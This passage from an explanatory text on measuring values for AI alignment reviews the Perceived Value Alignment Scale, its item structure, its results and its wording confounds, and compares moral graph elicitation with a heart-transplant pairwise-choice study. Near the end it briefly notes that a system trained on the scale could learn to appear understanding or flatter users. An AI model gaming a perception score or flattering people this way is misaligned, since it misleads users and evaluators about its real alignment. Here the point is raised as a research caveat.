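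Endorsement is better evidence of what people value if they have seen what their answers imply. Before asking Maria to approve a card that says "most years of life", a researcher should show her several decisions the card implies, including the hardest to accept, along with the decisions a rival card implies. Her approval still wouldn't show that her values are good, because someone with cruel values may examine every consequence and approve.

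Hegemann and colleagues developed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to measure whether users feel that an AI system shares their values. They collected 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires and reduced them to 13, using ratings from seven experts and then from about 600 members of the public. Eight items measure *value understanding*, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other five measure *value manifestation*, which is whether the system's actions reflect what the user wants. One of these items is "led me away from what I wanted".

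The scale is consistent, with a reliability of about 0.9 for both parts, and it responds to differences between systems. People who watched a self-driving car wait for oncoming traffic rated it 0.81 standard deviations higher on value manifestation than people who watched a car make a risky turn, but only 0.24 higher on value understanding. A travel agent that planned a trip to London, England, scored 0.96 standard deviations higher on manifestation and 0.45 higher on understanding than one that chose London, Ontario, and ignored the user's budget.

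Choosing the wrong London is mainly a mistake about facts. The result shows that the scale detects whether a system did what the user wanted, but not that it can distinguish a conflict of values from incompetence. Value manifestation also correlated at 0.67 with ratings of the system's reliability and competence. A better test would compare two equally competent systems with different priorities, such as a travel agent that looks for the cheapest hotel and one that looks for the hotel with the best treatment of staff.

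The items may also separate into two parts because of their wording. All eight understanding items are positively worded, and all five manifestation items are negatively worded. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which can make positive and negative items form two groups even if they measure the same thing. An earlier version had one positively worded manifestation item, but it fitted poorly and the team removed it. The different results for the two cars suggest that the parts do measure somewhat different things, but rewording half of the items in each part would show whether they do.

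Hegemann and colleagues didn't test whether scores stay the same over time, because they see perceived alignment as a result of an interaction rather than a lasting trait. No norms exist yet, so a score of 3.5 out of 5 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another system or version. The overall score can also obscure where a system fell short, since a system with 4.5 for understanding and 2 for manifestation gets 3.25, and so does one with the scores reversed.

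They suggest the scale could eventually help train AI systems, but warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to *appear* understanding. An interviewer that flatters people could already give this impression, so a study should combine the scale with tests that don't depend on the user's impression.

### Two methods side by side

The heart transplant study makes a useful comparison, because it used pairwise choices to build a complete policy.

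| Test | Moral graph elicitation | Heart transplant comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of held-out answers | No test of whether a card predicts its owner's later judgments | 75.8% correct, with the respondents' own consistency unknown |
| Agreement between methods | Compared participants' satisfaction with Pol.is, not the values each method found | Fitted weights and written explanations predicted about equally well, for 13 people |
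| Sensitivity to what should matter | Unclear, because people chose cards from other questions just as often | Covers six yearly results, but not how the policy treats individuals |
| Insensitivity to what should not | Needs other interviewers and reversed stories | Needs a version that shows the rates without the numbers of people affected |
| Endorsement after seeing consequences | High approval, but nobody had used a model trained on the graph | Questions show yearly consequences, but approving the finished policy is a separate step |
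| Perceived-alignment scale | Suitable once people can talk to a trained model | Suitable only if respondents watch the policy make decisions |

The heart study has better evidence that its weights describe how people answer its questions, but moral graph elicitation is more likely to reveal a consideration that nobody thought to include. The table doesn't show that either is the more valid measure of values, because an untested method may still work, and a method that predicts answers accurately may still leave out what people care about most.

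The missing prediction test would be easy to run. After the interview, each participant could choose between two unlabelled replies to a new user, one written from their own card and one from the card of someone who disagreed with them. A different model should write both replies in the same style, so that differences in tone don't influence the choice. If the cards carry no information about their owners, people will pick the reply from their own card about half the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points for 400 participants. If they picked it 70% of the time, that would be good evidence that the cards capture something about the people who approved them, but it wouldn't show which reply the girl ought to receive.
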